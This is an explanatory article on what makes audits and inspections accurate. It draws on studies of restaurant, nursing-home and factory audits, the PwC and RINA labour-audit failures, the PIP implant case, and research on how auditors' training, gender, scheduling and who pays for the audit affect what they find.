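# How auditor competence and identification with management affect audit accuracy

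## What an audit is and how its accuracy is measured

An audit checks an organisation against a standard, which may be a law, a set of accounting rules, a customer's contract or the organisation's own promises. Under ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the international guidance for the profession, an audit must be systematic, independent and documented, and the auditor gathers objective evidence to determine how far the organisation meets the standard. Auditors who follow the guidelines and work separately should reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances.

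Inspectors who see the same conditions often disagree about whether to cite a violation, meaning a recorded failure to meet the standard. In Seattle, two health inspectors saw the same restaurant use raw eggs in its Caesar dressing and disagreed about whether to cite it. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, and Becky Elias, who managed the local food programme, described the case in 2016. They had run a trial in which pairs of inspectors visited restaurants together and scored them separately. The inspectors disagreed nearly 60% of the time, because they differed in how they judged the size of the risks and read the food code. In *Does peer review work?* (2017), Ho also cited a study of forty nuclear inspectors whose rates of detecting violations ranged from under 10% to over 60%.

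Audit accuracy is how closely an audit's findings match the true state of the site. Both missed problems and false alarms reduce it. An auditor may leave out a problem because they never looked at that part of the site, did not know what the evidence meant, or decided not to report it. An auditor may also record a violation that was not there, so when two auditors report different things about the same site, the longer report can be the wrong one.

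### Who asks for an audit, and who relies on it

The auditor's relationship to the organisation determines the kind of audit. *1st, 2nd & 3rd Party Audits Explained*, published in 2026 by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), distinguishes the three kinds in the table below. The payment column gives the usual arrangement, which has exceptions.

| Kind of audit | Who asks for it | Who carries it out | Who usually pays | Who relies on it |
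|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal (first-party) | The organisation's management | Its own staff, or consultants acting for it | The organisation | Management |
| Customer (second-party) | A customer or business partner | The customer's staff or a contractor | The customer | The customer, when deciding what to buy |
| Third-party | A regulator, or the organisation itself when it needs a certificate or an audit opinion | An independent audit firm, a certification body or a public agency | The audited organisation, or a public agency | Regulators, investors, customers and the public |

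The American Society for Quality (ASQ) notes that a customer audit is based on a contract between the customer and the supplier. The audit's result can influence the customer's next purchase. A third-party audit can result in a certificate, a licence or a fine. ISO counts inspections by government agencies as third-party audits, so evidence about restaurant and nursing-home inspectors belongs with evidence about accountants.

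In many third-party audits, the buyer and the reader are different people. A company's management buys the audit of its accounts, while prospective shareholders and creditors rely on it. These readers do not see the details of the examination. Simunic and Stein (1986) argued in *On the economics of product differentiation in Auditing* that they therefore rely on the audit firm's brand name. A firm's reputation is a rough guide to how it performs across many clients, but it does little to show whether the auditor of a particular company examined the right records.

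### From looking to reporting

The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo gave the most widely used definition of audit quality in 1981. In a passage that Simunic and Stein quote, she defined it as the "market assessed joint probability" that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. "Joint" means that both things have to happen, so an auditor who discovers every breach but reports none has a quality of zero. "Market assessed" means that the definition refers to what buyers and investors believe about the auditor, which can differ from what the auditor would do.

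Discovery has two parts that can fail for different reasons, so it helps to split it. For a real violation:

P(recorded) = P(looks) × P(recognises, having looked) × P(reports, having recognised)

The extension is for exposition only and is not part of DeAngelo's definition. The first factor is the share of violations on the site that the auditor examined. The second is the share of examined violations that the auditor recognized as violations, and the third is the share of recognized violations that appeared in the report.

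Restaurant inspection has an example of each step. One veteran inspector in King County, which includes Seattle, routinely asked delicatessen managers to take their meat slicers apart. A year earlier, a slicer that was clean outside but dirty inside had contributed to a salmonella outbreak. An inspector who never asks for this fails at looking. The disagreement over raw eggs was about recognition, since both inspectors saw the dressing. As for reporting, the owner of a fast-food chain in Washington state told Ho and Elias that some inspectors had coached his staff verbally without writing the violations down.

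Now take a site with ten real violations. The probabilities that follow are inventions, chosen to make the arithmetic visible.

| Auditor | Looks | Recognises | Reports | Expected number recorded, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 5.0 |
| After training | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 6.1 |
| Identifies with the client | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Identifies with the client, after training | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.7 | 3.6 |

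The first auditor records about 5 of the ten violations. Training that lifts recognition from 0.7 to 0.85 raises that to about 6. The auditor might instead come to identify with the client, which in social psychology means feeling its managers' success and failure as the auditor's own. Such an auditor might probe less and let more things pass. If looking falls to 0.6 and reporting to 0.7, the report contains about 3 violations, and the same training raises the number only to about 3.6.

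Skill therefore does not always make up for lost objectivity, and with these numbers it cannot. An auditor who looked at 60% of the violations, recognised all of those and reported 70% of them would record 4.2 of the ten, still fewer than the untrained auditor in the first row. Training also adds less to the report of an auditor who identifies with the client, about 0.6 violations compared with about 1.1 for the first auditor, because some of what the auditor newly recognises goes unreported. But if identification lowered only the reporting rate, and only to 80%, the trained auditor would record 5.4 violations, more than the untrained auditor in the first row. Evidence is needed to establish how large the two effects are in practice.

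That evidence is hard to collect, because a report that omits a violation doesn't show which step failed. One solution is to watch auditors at work. State surveyors inspect American nursing homes under contract with a federal agency, and federal staff accompany them on some visits. *Nursing Homes* (2008), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, analysed 4,023 of these accompanied visits and identified two weaknesses that may have led state surveyors to understate problems: poor investigative skills, and poor ability to combine the information they collected and decide whether it showed a violation. These correspond roughly to looking and recognising. Observation is less informative about reporting, because surveyors have a strong reason to write down what they find when a federal official is present.

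### False alarms and the trouble with counting

In January 2010 a health inspector cited a New York bar for serving a cocktail with raw egg white because she judged the warning on its menu insufficient. After a public outcry the health department overruled her. By that ruling the citation was a false alarm, although a ruling made under public pressure is not perfect evidence of what the code required. False alarms cost the audited organisation money and damage its reputation, and managers learn from them to discount what auditors say.

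The three-step formula starts from real violations, so it does not account for false alarms. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that one auditor records five of the ten real violations and two that do not exist, while a second records seven real ones. Both reports list seven violations, but the first auditor found only half of the real ones, and two of the entries in that report are wrong.

The number of violations in a report is only a proxy for accuracy. Researchers use it because audit reports contain it, while the true number of violations is seldom recorded. *Monitoring the Monitors*, a large study of factory audits by Short, Toffel and Hugill, compared how many violations different auditors cited. Such a comparison most directly measures strictness, and it reflects accuracy only if the sites were alike and the extra citations were mostly correct.

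Random assignment satisfies the first assumption. New York assigned its restaurant inspectors at random, so over many visits each should have seen a similar mix of kitchens. Yet a 2009 audit found that some inspectors averaged as few as 15 violation points and others as many as 50, at a time when 28 points meant failure. Differences that large come from the inspectors, but they don't show whether the lenient or the severe inspectors were more accurate.

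Violation counts can also change when conditions do not. When King County introduced public restaurant grades, its inspectors began to cite fewer critical violations, the ones most directly linked to illness. The counts alone could not show whether restaurants had become safer or inspectors more reluctant to cite them. The county also had a separate team observe food handling without giving the restaurants any report, and by the eighteenth month that team had found no appreciable change in the risk factors. Ho and Elias (2019), in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*, interpreted the fall in citations as a sign that grading had made the inspectors less strict.

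### Four ways to get nearer the truth

The simplest way to measure an audit's accuracy is the back-check, in which a separate team repeats a measurement soon after the auditor has made it. Researchers did this with pollution readings from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Back-checks suit quantities such as emissions from a chimney or cash in an account. Conditions change between visits, so one discrepancy proves little. But if the auditors' readings are consistently more favourable than the back-checks across many sites, changing conditions are much less likely to be the reason. A back-check also covers only what somebody chose to measure, so it won't detect a hazard that the auditor missed.

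In a second blind audit, another team repeats the whole examination without using the first team's findings. The longest-running example in these sources is again from American nursing homes, where federal surveyors re-inspect a home that state surveyors have recently visited and compare the results only after finishing their own survey. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2010) analysed 1,139 of these resurveys from fiscal years 2002 to 2008. About 14% found at least one serious violation, meaning actual harm to residents or immediate danger of it, that the state team had missed. About 70% found at least one less serious violation that the state team had missed.

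These are among the most direct figures available on what auditors miss, but they need careful interpretation. The law allowed up to two months between the visits, during which residents could arrive or leave and their care could change. The federal agency later called for a gap of 10 to 30 working days and required the second team to include at least half of the residents the first team had sampled. For each new violation, the federal surveyors also had to judge whether it existed at the time of the first visit and whether the state team should have cited it, so the measurement still depends partly on opinion. The agency did not choose the homes at random, so the 14% cannot be generalized to all state surveys.

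Two auditors with the same training can share blind spots, but the overlap between their reports does give some information about how many violations there are. Suppose the first auditor records six violations and the second records five, with three in common. The second auditor found half of the first auditor's six. If they also found half of all the violations at the site, the total is about ten. This estimate assumes that the two auditors' misses are unrelated. If some violations are hard for everyone to see, the two lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. The second team may also have interests of its own. In 2026 the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) warned of potential conflicts of interest because some contractors that carry out nursing-home surveys for the states also carry out the federal surveys that check them.

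A tester can measure an audit's accuracy by planting faults, such as a false entry in the books or an expired certificate in a file, and checking whether the auditor records them. The tester knows in advance what the auditor should find, and can also count false alarms by including entries known to be sound. But the test covers only faults the tester thought of, which may be easier or harder to find than those that occur naturally. Nobody can responsibly plant a serious hazard in a working factory. The test also usually needs help from someone at the site, who may reveal it, and an auditor who suspects a test will look harder than usual.

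Finally, an audit's accuracy can be judged by what happens afterwards. If a company recalls a product or restates its accounts (corrects figures it has already published) after a clean audit, the auditor may have missed something. Singer and Zhang (2018), in *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery*, used the time taken to discover a misstatement as a proxy for audit quality. Readers of audits care about these outcomes, but they are rare and slow to appear. Some also stem from problems that arose after the auditor left, and an error that nobody discovers never leads to a restatement. Rosati et al. (2020), in *Cyber security Incidents and Audit Quality*, found that companies were less likely to restate their accounts in the two years after a data breach, and counted this among several signs of better auditing. That reading is reasonable and their other measures support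 it, but a fall in restatements alone could equally mean that more errors stayed hidden.

### Independence, objectivity and competence

People often confuse three qualities that affect an auditor's accuracy: competence, independence and objectivity. ISO defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results. For an auditor, that means looking in the right places and recognising a problem. Independence is freedom from financial, personal and organisational ties that could sway the audit, and objectivity is unbiased judgment.

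Independence concerns the auditor's circumstances, which an outsider can largely check from contracts, shareholdings and employment records, while objectivity is a state of mind that no outsider can inspect. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2025), a draft of the current edition, treats independence as the basis for objective conclusions, but an auditor can have one without the other. The draft acknowledges that internal auditors in a small organisation may be unable to be fully independent and asks them to make every effort to remove bias anyway. Conversely, an auditor who has no money at stake but has come to see the site as its managers do would pass most tests of independence despite lacking objectivity.

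DeAngelo's theory was mainly about financial incentives. She argued that large audit firms supply better audits because they have more to lose if they are caught hiding a breach, which would endanger their income from all their other clients. Simunic and Stein objected that she was vague about why this would also make auditors more likely to discover a breach. Fear of exposure gives a firm a motive to report what its staff find, but it does not help them know where to look, and it has little effect on an auditor who sincerely believes that the client has nothing to hide.

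## What auditors examine and whom they ask

An auditor with one day in a factory can examine only part of it. The choice of records, rooms and people largely determines which violations the auditor can find, however skilled the auditor is. Labour audits of factories are a clear example because their steps are fairly standard and an outside researcher once observed two and published what he saw.

### The steps of a factory audit

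Before an audit, someone has to decide how much notice to give the factory. TÜV Nord, a German certification company, agrees a plan with its customer before the visit, listing the documents to check and the people to interview. This lets the factory have the right records ready and the manager who understands them in the building. It also gives the factory time to rewrite records, coach workers or clear a blocked exit. An announced audit can therefore find violations that managers don't know about or can't fix quickly, but it is poor at finding those they can hide for a day.

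**Opening meeting.** The auditor and the managers then agree how the day will run. Sedex's *SMETA 7.0 Annex 5 Checklists* (2025) lists what the auditor should cover. Sedex is a membership organisation through which companies share audits of their suppliers, and SMETA is its audit method. The auditor should stress that interviews are confidential, agree who will join the tour, and confirm that the auditor, not the factory, will choose which workers to interview. If managers chose, they could pick the workers who know least or have most to lose.

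Time cards, payrolls and contracts are the best source on wages and hours if they haven't been falsified. A payroll that matches the time cards proves little if the same office prepared both. To test them, the auditor needs a record that nobody produced for the audit, such as a production log for a Sunday when the time cards show no work.

What an auditor can learn from a factory walk-through depends on the route, the time of day and the auditor's equipment. An auditor who tours only during the day shift doesn't see how the night shift works, and one without a sound meter can report that a room is loud but not that it breaks a legal noise limit.

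Workers can describe unpaid overtime, threats or harassment that no record contains. The US Department of Labor's *Steps in an Audit* advises auditors to interview them without management present, ideally away from the site, and to speak to worker organisations or local advocacy groups as well. Auditors who hear about unpaid Sunday work before they review the payroll know to look for it there.

**Closing meeting.** The auditor presents the findings to managers, and Sedex asks auditors to leave enough time to re-investigate if managers produce further evidence. This helps correct false alarms, since a manager can fetch a permit that seemed to be missing. But managers have no reason to point out a violation that the auditor missed. Sedex therefore tells auditors to press for union or worker representatives to attend, and the US Department of Labor adds a separate closing meeting with workers.

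### Two days with PricewaterhouseCoopers

In June 2000 Dara O'Rourke, an assistant professor at MIT who had inspected more than 100 factories in Asia, accompanied auditors from PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to garment factories near Shanghai and in Seoul. PwC, an accounting firm, was then the largest private monitor of factory labour and carried out over 6,000 factory audits in 1999. Five American universities had commissioned a study of the factories that made clothes with their logos, and O'Rourke recalled in Dollars & Sense's *Sweatshops 101* that he joined it as an outside evaluator at the request of student activists. He published his observations in *Monitoring the Monitors: A Critique of PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) Labor Monitoring* (2000), which has the same main title as the later study by Short, Toffel and Hugill.

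The Shanghai factory had 300 workers. Both auditors were financial accountants with short training in social auditing. They toured the floor for 45 minutes, starting at the end of the production line and jumping between sections. They used no checklist and took almost no notes. They then chose 25 workers, 15 from the floor because they looked young and 10 from the payroll because they were young or badly paid, and gave the list to the factory manager. O'Rourke doubted the sample because such workers were less likely to know the factory's general practices or to complain about them.

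One auditor interviewed all 25 workers in a manager's office, for seven to ten minutes each. She seldom looked up, answered some of the questions herself, and skipped several about discipline because they embarrassed her. For weekly working hours, she wrote either 50 or 60 for every worker. O'Rourke checked the time cards and found that one worker had logged 316.5 hours in April, about 74 a week, when the legal maximum for a month was 204. Some cards were nearly identical, as though one person had been punching in for others. The factory's managers typed the wage and hour data into PwC's spreadsheet themselves.

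The audit did produce findings. The auditors recorded 20 cases of illegal overtime and 20 of wrongly paid overtime, as well as locked exits, a missing alarm system and cutting machines without knife guards. They rated the factory's legal compliance "acceptable". O'Rourke's list of what they missed was longer:

- workers in flip-flops around hot dyeing machines, and others pouring dye without respirators
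- blocked aisles and unguarded chains
- spot cleaners with no label to identify their contents
- a piece-rate system that lay behind the overtime violations and probably left some workers below the minimum wage
- a union run by management, which the auditors treated as compliance with the workers' right to organise.

In Seoul, two auditors, both male accountants, spent five and a half hours at a factory with 60 workers, most of them women between 30 and 50. The factory's president led the 30-minute tour and brought each interviewee to a hallway outside the workroom. The auditors found that the company was not paying required medical insurance and pensions, and that the toilets needed signs. They skipped the questions on freedom of association because the factory had no union, but reported that the factory complied. Workers told them that the factory did not pay overtime rates, and the auditors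 advised the president to pay a "bonus" instead.

They also overlooked a spot cleaner called Benzol, a trade name for benzene, which causes cancer. One of the auditors interviewed a woman who worked with it but did not ask her about chemicals. In July, O'Rourke found the same product at a factory near Jakarta, where about 20 workers were exposed to it. Managers there said PwC had inspected the factory at least twice in the previous year. The Jakarta case is weaker evidence, because O'Rourke inferred the omission from conversations with Nike and Reebok without seeing PwC's reports. PwC staff had reportedly said that their fee covered only a review of management's documentation. If so, the benzene was outside the scope of the audit.

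O'Rourke's main criticism was that PwC took most of its information from managers and rarely checked it. He noted that the auditors in Shanghai chose the interviewees themselves, which qualifies the criticism a little. But the managers knew who was being interviewed and for how long, and could alter the records. Auditors might rely on managers like this because they identify with them, although inexperience or a tight schedule would also explain it.

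PwC rejected the report. In *M.I.T. Report Says Global Accounting Firm Overlooks Factory Abuses* (Greenhouse, 2000), Randy Rankin, the partner in charge of this work, said that the firm also observed factories and interviewed workers, and that its inspectors might have missed problem time cards because they checked only a sample. He conceded that they might not have recognised the benzene because they were not trained industrial hygienists. He told The Harvard Crimson (2000) that O'Rourke had projected two visits onto 6,000, that PwC selected its interviewees randomly and kept the interviews confidential, and that some of the alleged violations did not break local law. He added that the project's consultants, including O'Rourke, had hired PwC and given it its directives.

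Rankin was right that two visits cannot establish an error rate for thousands, and most of the details appear only in O'Rourke's published account. But O'Rourke's presence probably made these audits better than usual. The auditors had known for months that he was coming, and they noted many of the Shanghai hazards only after they saw him looking at them. The concession about benzene also matters, because more time in the factory would not have prevented that failure. The auditors walked through the room and spoke to the woman who used the chemical, but did not know what it was.

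### Two certificates that failed

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers. Three weeks earlier, on 20 August, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a labour standard that covers workplace safety (Clean Clothes Campaign, *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case*). RINA, an Italian certification company, had issued it. Two inspectors had visited the factory and found that it met the standard in nine areas, including health and safety, according to *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* (Walsh and Greenhouse, 2012). Bars on exits and windows kept the workers from escaping, according to a later report by the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour-rights group that has campaigned for the victims' families.

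RINA maintained that the factory had complied when the audit took place, about two months before the fire, and that photographs taken afterwards showed substantially different conditions. But Aleem Ahmed, who had worked at the factory for five years, said in testimony published by the Clean Clothes Campaign that the factory installed fire extinguishers only on the days when auditors came. Dawn's *Baldia factory fire, 2012* quotes a former president of the industrial estate who blamed the fire on sabotage, which would not explain why people were trapped, and a labour researcher who said that the factory had sealed its exits.

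If Ahmed was right about the extinguishers, the fault lay in the audit method. A careful inspector could have counted them on the day and still been deceived, because the factory could prepare for the visit. If the exits were barred during the audit, however, the fault lies with the inspectors or the firm that supervised them, because anyone who walked to the exits should have recorded the bars. The Clean Clothes Campaign notes that a subcontractor carried out the audit for RINA. No court finding in these accounts establishes whether the exits were barred that day. Survivors and labour groups complained to Italy's contact point for the OECD, which offers mediation in disputes with multinational companies. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*, RINA refused to sign the resulting agreement, which would have led to payments to the families.

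In the second case the manufacturer set out to deceive the auditor. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with industrial silicone that was not approved for medical use. DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* reports that about 300,000 women were affected. European law required PIP to have its quality system assessed by a "notified body", an independent organisation that checks medical devices before they go on sale. PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland. Such an audit examines whether a manufacturer has sound procedures and follows them, and the main evidence is the manufacturer's own paperwork. TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had deceived it with false documents.

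Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had received PIP implants in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that it could have detected the fraud through unannounced audits, product tests and a proper review of PIP's business records. In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to do any of these things, but had to act when it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect the end users of devices, but left national courts to decide whether a user could claim damages from them (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*).

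National courts had disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reported that a commercial court in Toulon found the company liable to French victims in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had deceived it, while the German courts that had heard such cases rejected liability. In January 2017, a month before the European ruling, a Toulon court ordered the company to pay €3,000 to each of 20,000 plaintiffs.

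Under the European court's reading, an auditor could have followed the directive without testing an implant or seeing an invoice for silicone. That part of the failure came from the audit method, which the law allowed. The auditor would be personally at fault only if they had seen a warning sign and done nothing. But an audit limited to documents the manufacturer chooses will seldom reveal the warning sign that triggers the duty to look further.

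### Problems that leave little on paper

Some violations are hard to find even when nobody tries to deceive the auditor. BSR, a business network that advises companies on social responsibility, analysed three years of Sedex audit reports. Of 235,000 failures to meet the standard, only 935, or about one in 250, were specific to gender, according to ISEAL's *Good intentions are not enough*. The most common of these were easy to see or to check on paper, such as having no separate toilets for women or no policy on sexual harassment.

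The count does not show how many problems the auditors missed, and they may have filed some under general headings such as discipline or working hours. It is still informative because of the kind of finding at the top of the list. Anyone who asks for the file can see that a harassment policy is missing, but harassment itself usually becomes known only if a worker trusts someone enough to describe it. ISEAL, which represents sustainability standards, attributes the pattern partly to audit schemes that concentrate on issues affecting the whole workforce.

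Freedom of association is similar. PwC audited 13 factories in seven countries for the American universities and found no violations of it, although some of the countries had a reputation for repressing unions. BSR's *Are You Ready to Incorporate Gender into Your Supply Chain Due Diligence?* attributes such gaps to audits relying mainly on document checks and little on workers' accounts. Guidance from the Partnership for Sustainable Textiles (2021) recommends that companies supplement audits with direct contact with local organisations, because audits have a limited ability to measure gender-based violence.

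### The inspector's day

Even with the method and the inspector held constant, the timetable can change the result. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, analysed 12,017 food-safety inspections by 86 inspectors at 3,399 establishments in Alaska, Lake County in Illinois and Camden County in New Jersey. They compared visits by the same inspector to the same establishment on different occasions, so a permanently dirty kitchen or a permanently strict inspector could not produce the results. In simplified form, their model was:

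log(expected violations cited) = pair constant + b₁ × inspections already done that day + b₂ × likely to overrun the shift + b₃ × violations at the previous establishment + b₄ × trend at the previous establishment + controls

The pair constant is a separate baseline for each combination of inspector and establishment. Because the model uses a logarithm, each effect is a percentage change in the number of violations cited.

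| Circumstance | Change in violations cited |
|---|---|
| Each inspection already done that day | 3.15% fewer |
| Visit likely to run past the inspector's usual finishing time | 5.07% fewer |
| Each violation cited at the previous establishment | 1.51% more |

By Ibanez and Toffel's figures, an inspector's fourth visit of the day yields about 9% fewer citations than it would have as the first. Inspectors also cite about 16% more violations after visiting a kitchen with ten violations than after a spotless one. Ibanez and Toffel attribute the first effect to fatigue. For the second, they suggest that a bad kitchen alters inspectors' mood and their expectations of the next establishment. A decline in the previous kitchen since its last inspection also affected citations at the next one, but improvement had no matching effect.

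Establishments whose inspections were likely to overrun had averaged 3.1 violations at their previous inspection, compared with 2.3 for the others. This suggests that inspectors do not leave the cleaner places until late in the day, and may do slightly the opposite.

The average inspection produced only about 2.4 citations, so each effect is a fraction of a violation per visit, but these add up over many visits. In the published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel estimated that inspectors would cite 11% more violations if the effects of a bad previous inspection were doubled and the effects of the daily schedule removed. This estimate assumes that every additional citation is a real violation, which their interviews with inspectors supported. But if inspectors who have just left a filthy kitchen sometimes cite the next one too harshly, part of the 11%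 would be false alarms. The case for limiting late inspections does not depend on this estimate. *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* reports that inspectors thought it feasible to limit the number of visits per day or make it more even from day to day, often at no extra cost.

### Surprise visits and interviews away from work

Human Rights Watch found that suppliers coach workers, keep double sets of books and hide children who work illegally, and that announcing an audit raises the risk of such tactics. These tactics are harder when the factory doesn't know exactly when auditors will come. An unannounced audit gives the factory no date, while a semi-announced one gives a period, such as a month, within which the auditors may arrive. Disney (2026) uses these definitions in its instructions for moving its supplier audits from announced to unannounced visits. Sedex's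 *Updates to SMETA guidance external consultation summary report* explains that Sedex considered abolishing announced audits but kept them. Sedex now recommends semi-announced or unannounced visits unless there are logistical or other valid reasons for an appointment.

Unannounced visits can still be easy to predict. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2025) examines American nursing homes, where inspectors arrive without notice but at fairly regular intervals. Homes reduced their effort in the months after an inspection and increased it as the next one approached, and patient survival followed the same pattern. The researchers estimated that unpredictable timing induces as much extra effort as a 10% increase in the number of inspections. Short and colleagues' estimate for unannounced factory visits comes from 16,795 audits, but the nursing-home study shows what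 happens between visits, when no auditor is present.

On a surprise visit, the manager who holds the payroll may be away, and the factory may refuse entry or be idle. Surprise visits also do little to expose records that a factory falsifies all year round. To detect these, the auditor needs to hear from someone who knows the true hours. Interviews away from the factory can provide this information because managers do not see who attends. O'Rourke suggested meeting workers at home or through organisations they trust, and offering telephone hotlines and prepaid mailers as safer ways to report problems.

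Such interviews take time that audit budgets often do not allow. Human Rights Watch reported prices from $645 to $3,700 per audit. It also found that pressure to cut costs limits off-site interviews and the checking of leads, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social audits insufficient in preventing remedying labour rights abuses*. Interviews also can't reveal hazards that workers don't recognize. When O'Rourke asked the workers near Jakarta about the benzene cleaner, they said they didn't think it affected their health.

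## How training and experience change what auditors find

The PwC auditors in Shanghai may have missed hazards because nobody had taught them what to look for. Testing this requires many audits by people with different amounts of training, preferably at the same factories. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed such a set of audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, an earlier version of which circulated as *Monitoring the Monitors*.

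The study uses records that one of the world's largest social-auditing companies provided on condition of anonymity. The company's several hundred employees spoke more than 30 languages. Between 2004 and 2009, its auditors carried out the 16,795 audits in the study, at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. About 70% of the audits were in China, and clothing was the most common industry. Every factory had at least two audits during the period, because the method compares audits of the same factory.

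The auditors answered yes or no to a common list of possible violations, such as blocked aisles or a missing evacuation plan. Short and colleagues counted only the categories that the company said applied in every industry and meant the same to auditors in every country. These were child labour, forced labour, working hours, health and safety, minimum wages, discipline, and the treatment of foreign workers and subcontractors. They left out freedom of association and collective bargaining, so the results can't show whether training helps auditors detect the suppression of unions. Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit, with a range of 0 to 75.

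### Comparing a factory with itself

In simplified form, the model was:

log(expected violations) = factory constant + b₁ × training courses + b₂ × years of service + b₃ × (years of service)² + b₄ × returning auditor + b₅ × all-female team + b₆ × mixed team + b₇ × supplier pays + controls

Statisticians call this a fixed-effects Poisson model. The Poisson distribution suits counts such as 0, 3 or 12, and the fixed effects are the factory constants. Like the pair constants in Ibanez and Toffel's model, they ensure that each factory is compared only with itself on other dates. The coefficient for training is 0.021, which means that the expected number of violations rises by about 2% with each extra course.

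Training is the number of the company's own auditing courses that the team's best-trained member had taken. Years of service is the number of years the team's longest-serving member had worked at the company. The squared term for years of service lets the effect of service grow or shrink as service lengthens.

The controls include the year, the buyer's country, the number of auditors and their average age. They also include whether a visit was the factory's first, second or later audit, because factories tend to improve. Auditors recorded about 0.9 fewer violations in a second audit than in the first, and about 2.8 fewer in a fourth. Without this control, an auditor who returned to an improved factory would look lenient.

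The table shows the main results relative to the average of 6.5 violations. A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce it.

| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations recorded | Percentage change | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each extra training course | 0.14 more | 2% more | Yes |
| A team member with a graduate degree | 0.18 more | 3% more | No |
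| All-female team, compared with all-male | 0.35 more | 6% more | Yes |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 0.43 more | 7% more | Yes |
| A team member who had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer | 4% fewer | Yes |
| Supplier or its agent paid, not the buyer | 0.6 fewer | 8% fewer | Yes |
| Unannounced visit | 0.2 more | 3% more | No |

By these figures, a team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses would record about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. The average was 2.25 courses, so this is a big difference in training. The courses taught skills such as interpreting national labour law and detecting a manipulated payroll. Training for a particular certificate, such as SA8000, and buyers' courses on their own programmes made no detectable difference.

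The number of violations found also rose with years of service, but each additional year added less. The model predicts 6.1 violations when the team's longest-serving member has been with the company for two years, 6.5 after four, and 6.7 after six or seven.

The results for graduate degrees and unannounced visits are not statistically significant, but they don't rule out an effect. The estimate for graduate degrees ranges from about 2% fewer violations to 8% more, and is this imprecise partly because 87% of the teams had no member with such a degree. The estimate for unannounced visits ranges from about 1% fewer to 7% more. Announced visits gave factories several weeks' notice, so a small effect is surprising if many factories used the time to hide violations.

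Based on the estimates in the table, it would take about two extra courses to make up for the lower count of an auditor returning to a factory, and about four to make up for the lower count when the supplier pays. This assumes that training helps every auditor equally. The model does not test whether it helps less when auditors are reluctant to report what they find.

### Whether the extra violations were real

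Auditors who report more violations may be stricter rather than more accurate, and Short and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot identify the precise mechanisms behind their results. There is a fairly good case that the training courses make auditors more accurate, because an auditor who has learned how factories falsify payrolls should find wage violations that others miss. But a course on labour law could also lead auditors to record trivial violations of it, and nobody re-audited the factories to see which happened.

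Experience could lead auditors to report more violations or fewer. Managers of auditors told the researchers that experience teaches "tricks of the trade", such as how to tell that a factory employs children when none are there on the day. But earlier research on government inspectors found that newcomers tended to cite everything, because they didn't know the industry well enough to judge which violations were dangerous, while experienced inspectors were more willing to let minor ones go. If factory auditors behave the same way, the levelling-off after six years might occur because auditors recognise more violations but report a smaller share of them. It might also occur because auditors have little left to learn by then.

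The results for women auditors also have several possible explanations. Social auditors said in interviews that factories tend to have mostly female workers and male managers, and that the workers speak more openly to women. If so, an all-male team would miss what workers would have told a woman. In Seoul, for instance, both PwC auditors who interviewed a mostly female workforce were men. Mixed and all-female teams did not differ significantly from each other, which is consistent with the effect depending on having at least one woman on the team.

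Short and colleagues also cite research in which women in government jobs followed rules more strictly than their male colleagues. If the same is true of auditors, some of the difference in their findings would come from women citing violations that men notice but don't cite. If workers confide more in women, an audit firm should put a woman on every team, but if men apply the rules more loosely, it could train them to apply the rules consistently. The researchers did not have data on the sex of each factory's workers, which would have helped them distinguish between the two explanations.

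The lower count for returning auditors fits other evidence on repeat visits. For example, *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) found that a new restaurant inspector in Florida reported 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit.

### Whether the company sent its best auditors to the worst factories

The company assigned auditors by language and availability rather than at random, and each team needed a qualified lead auditor. Lead auditors had about twice as much training and service as the others. If the company sent its best-trained auditors to factories it suspected of serious problems, they would find more violations even if their training had no effect.

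The factory constants deal with part of this objection. A factory that is always bad has a high baseline, so sending it good auditors every time would not produce the result. Short and colleagues also found that the teams' training varied almost as much between audits of the same factory (a standard deviation of 1.21 courses) as between different factories (1.32). If the company had reserved its trained auditors for certain factories, successive teams at one factory would have had similar amounts of training.

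The company might still have sent a stronger team because it had heard that a factory had recently got worse. To test for this, the researchers replaced each team's training and years of service with values predicted from the averages at the local office that supplied the team. News about one factory would not change an office's averages, but those averages do help predict a team's training and service. The correlation between office and team was 0.77 for training and 0.58 for years of service. The results did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary method.

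This check is reassuring, but it assumes that an office's average training affects the number of violations only through the team it sends. An office that trains its staff heavily may also have a strict manager who reviews their reports, which would raise the count regardless of the team's training. The researchers also used a simpler model because the full one was too large to compute in this form.

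They repeated the main analysis on four smaller sets of audits, leaving out in turn the buyers that always had all-female teams, audits by a single auditor, audits that followed an outside organisation's protocol, and each factory's first audit. They describe the results as "quite robust" because the direction and size of the effects were similar. That description fits the effects of years of service, women auditors and payment by the supplier well, since all three remained significant in every set.

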